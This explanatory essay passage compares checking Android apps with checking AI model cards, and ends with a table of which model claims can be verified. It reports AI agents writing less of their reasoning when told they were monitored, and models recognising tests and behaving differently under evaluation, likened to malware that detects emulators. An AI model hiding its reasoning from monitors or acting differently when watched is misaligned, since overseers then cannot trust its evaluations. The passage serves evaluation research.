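Monitoring may become less reliable too. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind UK AISI's review, says that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than expected. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less of their reasoning when told they were being monitored. Combining methods helps only if they fail in different ways. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three methods the company uses together: fixed tests, monitoring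 during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

### Apps can recognise tests too

Malicious Android apps have long tried to detect analysis. Researchers often run suspicious apps in an emulator, a program that imitates a phone on an ordinary computer. An app can check for signs of an emulator, such as a device identifier made up of zeros, a motion sensor that never registers movement, or an empty call log. If it finds them, it does nothing malicious. Some apps wait until an automated test is likely to be over.

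To keep an app from detecting a test, analysts usually use real phones, fake the device identifiers and fill the address book with plausible names, much as AI evaluators try to make their scenarios realistic. An analyst who finds the code that checks for an emulator can also remove it and watch what the rest of the app does. Suppressing a model's internal signs of test awareness is a rough equivalent, but researchers can't be sure that they have found every sign or that they have changed nothing else.

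The larger difference is that an analyst can check an app without relying on how it behaves in a test. WHYPER and CHABADA never run the app, so it can't fool them by behaving well under observation. If a test fails, the analyst can still examine the bytecode and the manifest, which lists the permissions that Android enforces. Someone checking a closed model usually has neither an enforced list of limits nor readable code. Their main evidence is the model's behaviour in tests, which is weaker evidence if the model can recognise that it is being evaluated.

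Readers can also infer less about the developer from a model that behaves differently in tests than from an app that does. Somebody had to write the app's check for an emulator. Such a check would be suspicious in a flashlight app, although banking apps and games may use similar ones to prevent fraud and cheating. A model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. A mismatch between its behaviour in tests and in use is a serious problem for readers of its card, but it isn't evidence that the developer set out to deceive them.

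### What carries over

| Kind of claim | Does the Android approach carry over? | What a checker can do |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's tools, access keys and network limits | Yes | Read the configuration, then attempt the forbidden access directly |
| What a tool or skill does | Yes | Compare its description with its code, and with similar tools |
| Technical facts about a model with public weights | Yes | Read the model's files |
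| Benchmark score | In part | Repeat the test with the same version and setup |
| Rate of unwanted behaviour | In part | Estimate the rate for stated inputs, and record signs of test awareness |
| General conduct, such as "rarely refuses" | In part | Set a threshold and test several ordinary setups |
| Safeguards on a hosted model | In part | Date the result and repeat the test |
| Conduct that is normal for similar models | In part | Use outliers to choose which transcripts to read |
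| A closed model's training data | Mostly not | Look for contradictions, or ask for records |
| How the developer tested or supervised the model | No | Compare the claim with logs and outside testers' accounts |
| A model never behaves in a certain way | No | Search for a counterexample, and report how far the search went |
| The card mentions every important behaviour | No | Search widely, and check the card against what the developer promised to disclose |
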